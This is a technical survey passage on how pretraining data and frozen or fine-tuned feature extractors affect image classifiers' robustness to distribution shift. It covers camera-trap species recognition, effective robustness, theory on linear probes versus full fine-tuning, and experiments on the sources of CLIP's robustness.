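# How training data and pretrained feature extractors affect the robustness of downstream models

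## From pretraining data to predictions under changed conditions

Pretraining means training a neural network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. Most AI systems now begin this way, because reusing a pretrained network takes far less data and computing power than starting from random weights. ImageNet, a standard pretraining dataset for vision, holds about 1.28 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A network that has learned to sort them can then be adapted to later tasks, called downstream tasks, such as recognising tumours, land use or wild animals.

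The downstream model reuses the feature extractor, the part of the pretrained network that turns an input into a vector of numbers for later layers or classifiers to use. These vectors and their positions relative to one another are called the representation. If pretraining places the vectors for fox photographs close together and far from those for badger photographs, even a simple classifier can learn to tell the two animals apart from a few examples. The same classifier will have a harder time if pretraining arranges the vectors mainly by lighting, and it may fail when the lighting changes from day to night.

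Pretraining data affect the final predictions indirectly. They shape the features, adaptation builds a classifier on those features, and the classifier is then applied to data unlike the data it learned from. How much the pretraining data influence the predictions depends a good deal on what changes between pretraining and prediction.

### A wildlife camera and three ways to adapt a network

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or motion sets it off. Ecologists use camera traps to monitor animals, and they want classifiers because they end up with far more photographs than they can sort by hand. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) illustrates current practice. Fergus started from DeepFaune, an openly released classifier of European animals built on DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. He continued its training on 42,719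 image crops covering 28 UK classes, and the resulting model correctly classified 88.8% of images from a British citizen-science project. When he applied the same training procedure to a DeepFaune version built on the newer DINOv3, accuracy reached 90.6%. The UK training data had not changed, so the gain came from the starting network. The gain was small, though, and the DeepFaune-based models did not differ significantly on a stricter subset of 1,850 images.

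Suppose a team has photographs from one set of cameras, labelled by species, and a pretrained feature extractor f that turns a photograph x into a vector f(x). Training a linear probe is the least computationally demanding way to use the labels. The team keeps the weights of f fixed, computes f(x) for every photograph (these vectors are called frozen features), and trains a linear classifier on them. For each species c, the classifier learns a list of weights w_c and a constant. It scores each species by multiplying the features by that species' weights and adding up the products and the constant, then predicts the species with the highest score. Because a probe can only reweight what the features already contain, it can't separate red and grey squirrels if f gives them practically the same vectors.

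Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights, including those of f, on the labelled photographs. This can change the features, so the network can learn to tell the squirrels apart. It can also learn to recognise the tree stump in front of one camera, if that helps it classify those photographs. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, note that full fine-tuning usually performs better than the alternatives on data like the training data, but it may not do so on other data. Some teams train a linear probe first and then fine-tune all the weights, because this can improve performance on both kinds of data.

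Zero-shot use needs no labelled photographs from the task. It requires a network pretrained on images together with text, such as OpenAI's CLIP, so that a picture and a matching description receive similar vectors. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tried this with BioCLIP 2, a model of the same family that can name over 800,000 species. They put each species' common name into a standard phrase, turned the phrase into a vector w_c, and predicted the species with the largest product of w_c and f(x). This is the linear probe's formula without the constant, with weights that come from text instead of labelled pictures. When given a list of the species expected at each site, the zero-shot classifier exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of 546 camera traps, but its accuracy was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

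### What changes when the data shift

A downstream model is trained and first tested on data from the reference distribution, then applied to data from a different one, the shifted distribution. For the wildlife classifier, the reference distribution consists of photographs from the original cameras, and the shifted distribution consists of photographs from cameras elsewhere.

A pretrained network can still lose accuracy when conditions change. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on camera-trap photographs from the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of animals in new photographs from the same locations and 41.04% in photographs from locations absent from training. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new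 locations. The mix of species was similar overall in the two sets of locations, so a change in species probably does not explain the loss.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains a larger version of the same test, which is now a standard one. It has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, covering 182 classes and split by camera. Models are scored by macro F1. For each species, this combines the share of its animals that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are right. The scores are then averaged over species, so rare ones count as much as common ones. A standard model scored 47.0 at known cameras and 31.0 at new ones.

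The shift may not account for all of such a gap. If the new locations were harder, with denser vegetation for example, even a model trained there would do badly. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to compare models trained with and without data from the shifted distribution on the same shifted test set. For the camera traps they settled for the simpler comparison, because randomly dividing many cameras should leave the two groups about equally difficult.

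Shifts also differ in kind, and the most important distinction for pretraining is the one Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw between in-support and out-of-support shifts. An in-support shift changes how often kinds of input occur, but every input could still have come from the reference distribution. In their example of a cat and dog classifier, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors in the reference data, and the shifted data reverses these proportions. Every shifted photograph, such as one of a dog on a sofa, could have appeared in training. An out-of-support shift introduces inputs that the reference distribution could not reasonably have produced, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs has to work at night.

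Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe novelty more formally, using attributes of the data such as colour or the hospital a scan came from. Some value of an attribute has probability zero in training but not in testing. For example, a training set of coloured shapes might contain no red ones. They also require training to include at least two other colours, since otherwise a model could not learn that colour is irrelevant to shape.

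Real shifts are rarely purely of one kind. For example, new cameras record backgrounds and viewpoints that no reference camera recorded, and also familiar species in different proportions. The word "reasonably" in the definition also leaves room for judgement about what counts as new. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make that judgement by training a second classifier to distinguish reference images from shifted ones. They count a shifted image as in-support if the classifier indicates that it could well have come from the reference data.

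A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not under other conditions. In the cats and dogs example, suppose there are equal numbers of each animal and a classifier uses only the setting, answering "cat" indoors and "dog" outdoors. It scores 90% on the reference data. If the proportions are reversed, it scores 10%, even though the new data contain no unfamiliar kinds of picture. For camera traps, the obvious candidate is the background, since a fixed camera photographs the same scene repeatedly and a species that frequents one spot appears against the same vegetation.

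Average accuracy can hide this sort of failure even before any shift. The setting-only classifier averages 90% but gets every outdoor cat wrong. If the groups are indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs, its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over predefined groups in the data, is 0%. Koh and colleagues report a less extreme case from a real dataset of online comments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the groups depend on the demographic identities that a comment mentions. A standard model had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. The measure is useful only if somebody has defined the right groups, and nobody could have computed it in the cat and dog example without a record of which cats were outdoors.

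### Measuring robustness above a baseline

Robustness here means keeping accuracy when the distribution shifts, for example when a fox appears in front of an unfamiliar hedge. The word also commonly means resistance to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make a classifier err, often by changes too small to see. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to naturally occurring shifts.

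Even for natural shifts, accuracy on shifted data alone is a poor measure of robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted data because it was more accurate to begin with, but it lost 14 points while the first lost five. To separate robustness from initial accuracy, Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness, which measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what would be expected from a baseline set of models with the same reference accuracy.

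To establish the baseline, researchers first take models trained from scratch on the reference data, with different architectures and settings, and measure each one's accuracy on both the reference and the shifted test set. They then plot each model as a point, with reference accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. On many shifts the points lie close to a straight line, as *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) showed for several datasets.

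The line is straighter if both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 80% has about 0.84, and 97.7% has about 2. Ordinary accuracies crowd together near 100% because they cannot go any higher, and the probit scale stretches them out again, so that a step from 97% to 98% counts for more than a step from 50% to 51%. Researchers then fit a slope a and an intercept b to the baseline models by least squares. For any other model, they read off the expected shifted accuracy from the line, convert it back with Φ, and subtract:

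effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b)

In an invented example, the fitted line is shifted probit = 0.9 × reference probit − 0.5. A pretrained model with 80% reference accuracy has a reference probit of 0.842. The line gives a shifted probit of 0.9 × 0.842 − 0.5, or about 0.257, which corresponds to an expected shifted accuracy of about 60.2%. If the model actually reaches 68%, its effective robustness is 7.8 percentage points. The table compares this model, A, with two other invented models, using the same line.

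| Invented model | Reference accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60.2% | 68% | +7.8 points |
| B | 90% | 74.3% | 72% | −2.3 points |
| C | 60% | 39.3% | 45% | +5.7 points |

Model B is the best choice for the shifted data despite its negative effective robustness. Model C has respectable effective robustness but is wrong more than half the time. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a method for improving robustness raise accuracy on the shifted data as well as effective robustness.

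The measure is still useful for studying pretraining data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) points out that training on a larger sample from the same distribution moves a model along the line but not off it. A model well above the line has therefore gained something that more reference data of the same kind would not have provided.

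All of this assumes a clear linear relation between reference accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make models with better reference accuracy do worse on shifted data. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that a line with a single bend fits a set of ImageNet models about as well as the probit line. Choosing a baseline is also difficult when the models being compared have different training data, a problem that *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses.

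### What each kind of evidence can establish

Claims about pretraining and robustness rest on very different kinds of evidence, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating these kinds of evidence as interchangeable.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, for the case where the reference inputs all lack variation in certain directions. Training then leads to the same behaviour on inputs of the reference kind whatever the starting weights. The starting weights, which pretraining sets, affect predictions only on inputs that vary in the missing directions. This explains why pretraining might help with night photographs and do nothing for the reversed cats and dogs. The theorem does not show whether deep networks behave the same way, because their features change during fine-tuning and the theorem's model has no learned features.

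Controlled experiments can establish whether changes in pretraining data cause changes in robustness. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrain networks on altered datasets and fine-tune them on the same wildlife photographs. They then test the networks on photographs from cameras not used in training, measuring macro F1 instead of accuracy. Effective robustness falls when they use fewer pretraining images but keep the same classes, and the smaller number of images is the natural explanation. The effect could differ for another downstream task or with pretraining on a billion images.

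Comparisons of released models cover that larger scale because others have already paid for the training. But the models differ in many respects at once. A network pretrained on more images often also has a different architecture, labels and training recipe, so a correlation between the amount of data and robustness may be due to one of these. Such comparisons are useful for showing how general a pattern is and for finding exceptions to a supposed rule.

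Tests under realistic conditions show whether a failure occurs where it would matter, but they usually leave its cause open. Jeon and colleagues replayed their camera-trap archives in chronological order, updating BioCLIP 2 with all the labelled photographs so far and testing it on the next period. Across twenty traps that they report individually, ordinary full fine-tuning scored 53.2% on average, against 75.8% for the same model without fine-tuning. The 53.2% alone doesn't show whether the pretrained features or the fine-tuning was at fault. A recipe that updated fewer parameters and compensated for rare species reached 82.2% from the same starting network, so much of the damage came from how they fine-tuned it.

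## What theory proves about pretrained features and robustness

The camera-trap replay showed that fine-tuning can make a good network worse, but not how this happens. Proofs can explain it, at least in models simple enough to follow each weight from its starting value to its final one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem about logistic regression is the simplest case, because the pretrained weights apply directly to the input, with no separate feature extractor.

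### The part of the weights that training leaves alone

An input x is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1, and the model has one weight for each number. The score, written w·x, is a weighted sum as in a linear probe, but without the constant. The model predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training minimises the logistic loss,

L(w) = sum over the training examples of log(1 + exp(−y × w·x)),

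which is small when the scores have the right signs and are far from zero. The training method is gradient descent, which starts from initial weights w_init and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Pretraining enters only through w_init.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The reference inputs lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions, as points in a room might all lie on the floor. The loss also has a minimum that some finite weights reach. With a suitable step size, gradient descent then converges to

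final weights = w_ref + (the part of w_init perpendicular to the subspace),

where w_ref lies in the subspace and depends only on the reference data.

A single step of gradient descent is enough to see why. It changes w by

step size × sum over the training examples of y x / (1 + exp(y × w·x)),

and every term in that sum is a training input x multiplied by a number. If all the training inputs have a zero in second place, so does the whole sum, and no number of steps can alter the second weight. In general every step lies in the subspace, so the perpendicular part of w_init survives unchanged. It has no influence on training either, since adding it to the weights leaves w·x the same for every training input. Two runs whose initial weights differ only in this part therefore take exactly the same steps. Within the subspace the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, so it has one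 lowest point and every run ends above or below that point.

Suppose every training input is (1, 0), on the first axis, and about 88% of them have the label +1. The best first weight is then about 2, because logistic regression turns a score of 2 into a probability of 88%. The fitted part w_ref is therefore (2, 0). If the pretrained weights are (5, 3), training moves the 5 to 2 and leaves the 3 unchanged, giving (2, 3).

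| Initial weights | Final weights | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (−0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | +2 | −1 |
| (5, 3) | (2, 3) | +2 | +2 |
| (5, −3) | (2, −3) | +2 | −4 |

The shifted input (−0.5, 1) lies off the axis, so its predicted label depends on the initial weights. Starting from (5, 3) corrects an error that the model trained from zero would make if the true label is +1, but introduces an error if it is −1. The reference data gives no evidence about which label is correct, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that pretraining can hurt extrapolation. On the axis, pretraining makes no difference, and all three models get the same 12% of the training examples wrong.

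In this model, pretraining cannot help with an in-support shift, because such a shift brings no inputs from outside the subspace. An out-of-support input can also lie in the subspace. For example, an input at (−50, 0) is still on the axis, so the initial weights do not affect its score. The theorem is therefore consistent with pretraining helping with some out-of-support shifts, but does not imply that it helps with all of them.

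The theorem also describes only the end of training. If training stops early, the first weight may still be between 5 and 2, so pretraining affects predictions on the axis too. Weight decay, a common loss term that penalises large weights, would instead reduce pretraining's influence by pulling the preserved 3 towards zero.

The assumption that the loss has a minimum fails whenever the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly. If all the inputs at (1, 0) had the label +1, a first weight of 10 would give a lower loss than 2, and 20 a lower loss than 10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the loss then has no finite minimiser and the weight vector grows without limit, although its direction converges. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this direction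 is that of the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. According to *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018), this direction does not depend on the initial weights.

On separable data, then, the preserved part of the initial weights gradually loses its influence. In the example, the second weight stays at 3, so the score at (−0.5, 1) is 3 minus half the first weight, and it turns negative once the first weight passes 6. Soudry and colleagues show that the direction converges very slowly. In this example, each unit increase in the first weight takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the previous one, so the effect of pretraining could still be visible after an ordinary length of training.

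The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. A dataset with fewer examples than dimensions always lies in a smaller subspace, as the theorem requires. But if those examples are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others, some weights will fit every label and the loss has no minimum. Both assumptions hold only if no linear rule fits every label and the data lack variation in some direction. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, so it is not obvious that both assumptions hold for them.

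### Why full fine-tuning can spoil good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) study a model with two linear layers, which has the feature extractor that logistic regression lacks. A matrix B turns the input x, a list of d numbers, into k features. A list of k weights v, usually called the head, combines the features into a prediction v·(Bx). They have in mind a d of around 10,000 and a k of around 100. The model predicts a number instead of a class, and training minimises the squared error.

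Kumar and colleagues assume that an ideal head applied to an ideal extractor's features gives the true outputs exactly, and that the pretrained extractor differs from the ideal one by at most a small error ε once the features have been rotated to match. The training inputs span only some of the input dimensions (for example, 5,000 of 10,000), while the shifted inputs vary in all of them. They suggest that pretraining on both reference and shifted inputs could produce such good features, but in their theorems they assume these features rather than derive them from pretraining data.

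A linear probe trains the head v and keeps the feature extractor B fixed. Full fine-tuning changes both, and each change to B is built from the training inputs, so features change only along the directions in which the training data vary. This restriction preserved the benefit of pretraining in logistic regression, but it causes a problem here because the same head is applied to both changed and unchanged features.

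An invented example with two input numbers and one feature illustrates the problem. The pretrained extractor computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the true output is 4/3 of that, or about 0.8x₁ + 1.07x₂. The pretrained feature is therefore perfect, and only the head has to be learned. All the training inputs have x₂ = 0, and the head starts at 0.

A linear probe increases the head's value to 4/3, which makes its predictions on the first axis correct. Its predictions on the second axis are then also correct, even though it was trained on no data there.

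Full fine-tuning also raises the head, but it raises the first feature weight from 0.6 at the same time, because either change reduces the error. The error reaches zero when the product of the two is 0.8, which happens with a head of 0.8 and a first feature weight of 1. The second feature weight is still 0.8, since no training input could change it, but the head now multiplies it by 0.8 instead of 4/3. The fine-tuned model computes 0.8x₁ + 0.64x₂, which fits the training data exactly but is 40% too low on the second axis.

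The values 0.8 and 1 come from a quantity that gradient descent with very small steps conserves, namely the square of the head minus the square of the first feature weight. It is −0.36 at the start (0² − 0.6²) and −0.36 at the end (0.8² − 1²). A general version of this invariant is the main tool in Kumar and colleagues' proof. To be right in the directions that the training data lack, the head has to come close to the ideal head. A random or zero head usually starts far from it, and the invariant means that a head can't move far without changing the features along the training directions. If the head gets close enough to be right in the missing directions, the changed features cause errors in the training directions. The result is a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning:

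√(shifted error) ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here σ is how much the shifted inputs vary along the direction where they vary least, and ‖w‖ is the length of the true overall weight vector. The angle θ is the largest angle between the pretrained feature directions and the directions missing from the training data, and φ measures how badly the initial head is aligned with the ideal one. The bound holds throughout training, so with perfect features, stopping earlier or later does not remove the error. In the invented example, the head rises from 0 to 0.8 and never comes near 4/3.

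If the features are poor, ε is large and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem is therefore a warning about fine-tuning *good* features. Kumar and colleagues also prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the linear probe's error under distribution shift becomes vanishingly small compared with that of full fine-tuning. This result also requires that the training data have more dimensions than there are features and that no feature direction be perpendicular to the data. These conditions ensure that the training examples determine the whole head. On the reference distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect and it converges to a local minimum, because it can adjust the features to fit the training data and a probe can't.

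Their analysis also suggests why it can help to train a linear probe first and then start full fine-tuning from the probe's head. In the invented example, the probe's head of 4/3 already fits the training data, so fine-tuning has no error to reduce and changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove the general version only for perfect features, where a probe alone does just as well, and they describe it as a first cut. They could not find an upper bound on the two-step method's error with imperfect features. They also prove only that full fine-tuning errs in some of the missing directions, and conjecture that it errs in all of them. Their experiments on deep networks mostly matched the theory's predictions.

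### How sensitive features limit a linear probe

In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) study models that combine a feature extractor f with a linear head. The extractor can be any deep network, and the model computes Wf(x), where W has one row for each class. They examine adversarial robustness, asking how much damage an attacker can do by adding any change δ smaller than a limit r to each input.

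Their central quantity is the adversarial sensitivity score. For each of n inputs, one looks for the permitted change that moves the feature vector furthest, and then averages the distances:

sensitivity score = (1/n) × sum over inputs of max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with ‖δ‖ < r

Computing it takes no labels, so a team can do it before choosing a downstream task. The bound for a given set of inputs is

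average increase in loss under attack ≤ C × L(W) × sensitivity score.

L(W) measures the size of the head's weights. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, it is the length of the longest row of W. The constant C limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores, and for cross-entropy it is 2.

The proof bounds how much an attack can change the loss. When the change δ moves the feature vector by some distance, each class score changes by at most that distance times the length of the class's row in the head's weight matrix, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The loss then changes by at most C times the largest change in a score. To extend the bound from n inputs to the whole distribution, Nern and colleagues assume that the loss never exceeds M and add a term for sampling error, M × √(log(2/ρ)/(2n)). The extended bound holds with probability at least 1 − ρ.

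The bound is loose. With a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and a probe for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the score was 0.98 and L(W) was 4.4. These values allow the loss to rise by about 8.6 under attack, but the measured rise was 0.74. The formula still suggests keeping the head's weights small, since that lowers the bound. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights in the same probe, L(W) fell to 2.1 and the rise in loss to 0.46, with the features unchanged.

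A separate guarantee covers individual predictions. A prediction cannot change if no permitted change to the input moves the features further than a threshold distance. To calculate the threshold, each rival class is given a ratio, which is the predicted class's score minus the rival's, divided by the length of the difference between their rows of W. The threshold is the smallest of these ratios. In the same CIFAR-10 test, 13.4% of images met this condition, and all of them withstood the attack. Accuracy under attack was 42.2%, so many images withstood it without meeting the condition.

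The score tends to rise when the downstream inputs differ from the pretraining inputs, which connects this theory to pretraining data. Nern and colleagues tested two networks pretrained with adversarial examples. The scores on the networks' own pretraining data were 1.0 for the CIFAR-100 network and 1.27 for the ImageNet network. The table gives results for linear probes on other datasets.

| Pretraining data | Downstream data | Sensitivity score | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
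|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (landscapes and street scenes) | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

The two very high scores occur in the same cases as the two collapses. Among the lower scores, a higher score does not reliably mean a larger loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-100 network lost slightly more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST, although its score on CIFAR-10 was less than half as high. The two networks can't be compared with each other because the attacks on the CIFAR-100 network were eight times as strong. Even with equally strong attacks, the scores would not be comparable across networks, because doubling all the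 features and halving the head's weights doubles a model's score without changing its predictions.

Image size accounts for part of the collapse on CIFAR-10. Nern and colleagues had enlarged the images from 32 to 256 pixels a side to suit the ImageNet network. When they enlarged them only to 64 pixels, the score fell from 15.7 to 8.2 and accuracy under attack rose to 48%, but accuracy without attack dropped to 64%.

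A cleaner experiment kept CIFAR-100's images and labels but corrupted the images by increasing amounts before training the probe. As the corruption became more severe, the score rose steadily and accuracy under attack fell steadily. The strongest noise raised the score from 0.835 to 0.949 and lowered accuracy under attack from 46.8% to 40.9%, while the strongest zoom blur brought them to 1.195 and 35.5%. Accuracy without attack fell by less than four points in either case, so most of the extra loss under blur was a loss of robustness.

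The score is much less useful once the features can change. Nern and colleagues found that the score before fine-tuning did not predict how well robustness survives it. Full fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 raised the score from 0.98 to 8.93 and cut accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%. For the ImageNet network on the same task, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 38.4%.

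The bound also concerns small changes made by an attacker, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to those often fails to carry over to natural shifts. The inequality itself would apply to any two inputs, so if daytime and nighttime photographs of the same fox have nearly the same feature vectors, a linear probe must give them nearly the same scores. But the nighttime photograph lies far outside the small region that the sensitivity score covers, so a low sensitivity score is no evidence that the two vectors are close. A low sensitivity score also doesn't make features useful, since an extractor that gives every input the same vector has a perfect score of zero.

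### What lets a predictor work in a new domain

That constant extractor is stable but discards everything needed to tell a fox from a badger. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) worked out exactly what a representation must keep and discard. They consider a set of domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object, and a predictor trained on the representation in one domain and used in another.

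Several predictors that use the same representation may achieve the lowest possible error in the reference domain. The representation is judged by whichever of them has the highest error in the shifted domain, since the trainer might pick that one. The score averages this worst-case error over pairs of domains.

The best prediction for an input must be the same in every domain where that input occurs. Ruan and colleagues also require every domain to contain the full set of best predictions, which for ordinary classification means that every class appears in every domain. The trainer has unlimited reference data and can choose any predictor at all, however complicated. Under these assumptions a representation is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

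- It keeps enough information for a single predictor to reach the lowest possible error across all the domains.
- It has the same support in every domain, meaning that the same set of feature vectors can occur in each.

The condition on support is weaker than the one behind many earlier methods, which try to make each feature vector equally frequent in every domain. Foxes can be common in one domain and rare in another, as long as the same feature vectors occur in every domain.

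If foxes at night produce vectors that no daytime photograph produces, a predictor can be perfect by day and still label every one of those vectors a badger, and no amount of daytime data would rule it out. Equal support is therefore necessary, but it isn't enough by itself, because an extractor could achieve it by giving foxes at night the vectors of badgers by day. Under both conditions, each vector has one best prediction that holds in every domain. A predictor with minimal error by day must make that prediction at every vector that occurs by day, and the same vectors occur at night. Such a representation always exists under the assumptions, since one can give a single vector to all the inputs that share the same best prediction. This construction is impractical because it requires knowing the best predictions in advance.

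Ruan and colleagues also prove that nobody can find a good representation from the reference domain alone. For every shifted domain on which a representation learned that way beats a constant one, there are many others on which it does worse. This suggests that pretraining can supply the missing knowledge if it includes data from the domains that matter. In one experiment, they trained the extractor on either all four domains of an image dataset or all but the shifted domain, then tested the worst-case predictor on the shifted domain. Its average log likelihood there was −0.8 with all four domains and −4.2 with three, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

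Ruan and colleagues prove that pretraining does not always need labels for this. It can be enough to pair each input with something else, such as a caption, and train the extractor to retain whatever information predicts the paired item. The pairs must preserve the distinctions that the task needs, and the same kinds of pair must occur in every domain. Captions come close, since a photograph and a sketch of a dog may both carry the caption "a dog", although some captions contain the word "sketch". Pairing an image with a cropped or recoloured copy of itself does not qualify, because a recoloured sketch still looks like a sketch. Ruan and colleagues offer this as a reason for the robustness of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. However, the proof also requires the support condition, which CLIP's training does not enforce.

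Poor coverage in the pretraining data seems to explain why CLIP features did worse on camera-trap images. A linear classifier on frozen CLIP features scored 36.9% on a camera-trap benchmark, against 53.0% for a fully fine-tuned ImageNet network, although it beat that network on three other image benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues think that CLIP's pretraining data probably did not cover such images. Fine-tuning may also have contributed to the gap, because it let the ImageNet network adapt its features to the animals.

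The result describes only perfect representations, and Ruan and colleagues leave open how gradually performance declines as representations become less perfect. They expect that the support condition can be relaxed for restricted predictors. Kumar and colleagues' model is an example, because a linear head cannot assign an output to each new vector independently. The training examples therefore need only vary in every feature direction for a probe on perfect features to work everywhere, including on vectors absent from the training data.

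### From linear models to deep networks

| Result | Model | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Logistic regression on raw inputs | Reference inputs lie in a smaller subspace; the loss has a minimum | Initial weights affect predictions only outside the subspace |
| Kumar and colleagues | Two linear layers | Nearly ideal features; shifted inputs vary in directions that the training data lack | A linear probe extrapolates better than full fine-tuning |
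| Nern and colleagues | Any extractor with a linear head | The loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in scores | Sensitivity of the features limits the damage from an attack |
| Ruan and colleagues | Any extractor with any predictor | Each input has the same best prediction in every domain; reference data are unlimited | Keeping task information and equal support is necessary and sufficient |

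These differences matter for the cat and dog classifier that relies on the setting. In Ruan and colleagues' theory, this failure cannot occur if the animal is recognisable in every photograph. With unlimited data and a free choice of predictor, relying on the sofa gives a higher error than relying on the animal, so no optimal predictor does it. Real training sets are finite and real models are restricted, so a model may still rely on the sofa. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theory, such a failure can occur, and changing the initial weights does not repair it. The two results are compatible, but only the second can be used to tell whether better pretraining will fix a spurious feature.

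None of the four results derives the features that a network would learn from a given pretraining dataset. Ruan and colleagues come closest with their result on captions, but it concerns an extractor that solves their training problem perfectly. Kumar and colleagues assume nearly ideal features, and Nern and colleagues measure the sensitivity of whatever features they have.

Nern and colleagues' bound covers deep feature extractors as long as the head is linear. The two results that track training have not been proved for deep networks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' argument works because each weight update is a combination of the training inputs, which stay fixed. In a deep network, each layer's updates are combinations of that layer's own inputs, which change as earlier layers train. The subspace these inputs span changes too, so a part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to it at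 the start may not stay perpendicular. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use their theorem only as an intuition to test on deep networks.

Kumar and colleagues let the features change in their theory, but their extractor is linear, so a change along one direction leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. Deep networks contain non-linear units that respond to many different inputs, so an update from a daytime photograph can alter the features of a night-time one. Kumar and colleagues measured how far features moved when they fine-tuned a deep network to recognise 17 categories of animal. The shifted images showed different types of animal from the training images, such as polar bears instead of black bears. On average, the feature vectors moved by 0.0188 for reference images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The shifted features moved less, as the theory predicts, but still almost 90% as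 far. Some of that movement is consistent with the linear theory, since photographs of polar bears and black bears vary in many of the same directions.

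## Experiments that change the pretraining data

The theorems apply to existing features, so they are little help in choosing a pretraining dataset. Researchers can study that choice directly by pretraining networks on altered versions of a dataset. Because each version requires a separate pretraining run, most of these experiments use far less data than the largest current models do.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

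Much of this work began as an attempt to explain the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set of new photographs collected by closely following the procedure used for ImageNet's own test set. CLIP models lose only about six points, and they are also more robust to many other distribution shifts.

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet models in several ways. It trains its feature extractor, the image encoder, alongside a text encoder, using a contrastive loss that moves each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector and further from those of other captions. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues investigated which differences mattered for robustness. They considered the number of training images,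 their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether captions make models more robust. This required images with both captions and class labels, so the paper introduced ImageNet-Captions, which pairs 463,622 ImageNet training photographs with their original Flickr text. The text included the class name in 94% of cases. The same kind of image encoder was then trained either with captions and the contrastive loss or with class labels and ordinary classification. On most shifts, both groups of models followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted data, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder made the caption-trained models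 more accurate but gave them no extra effective robustness.

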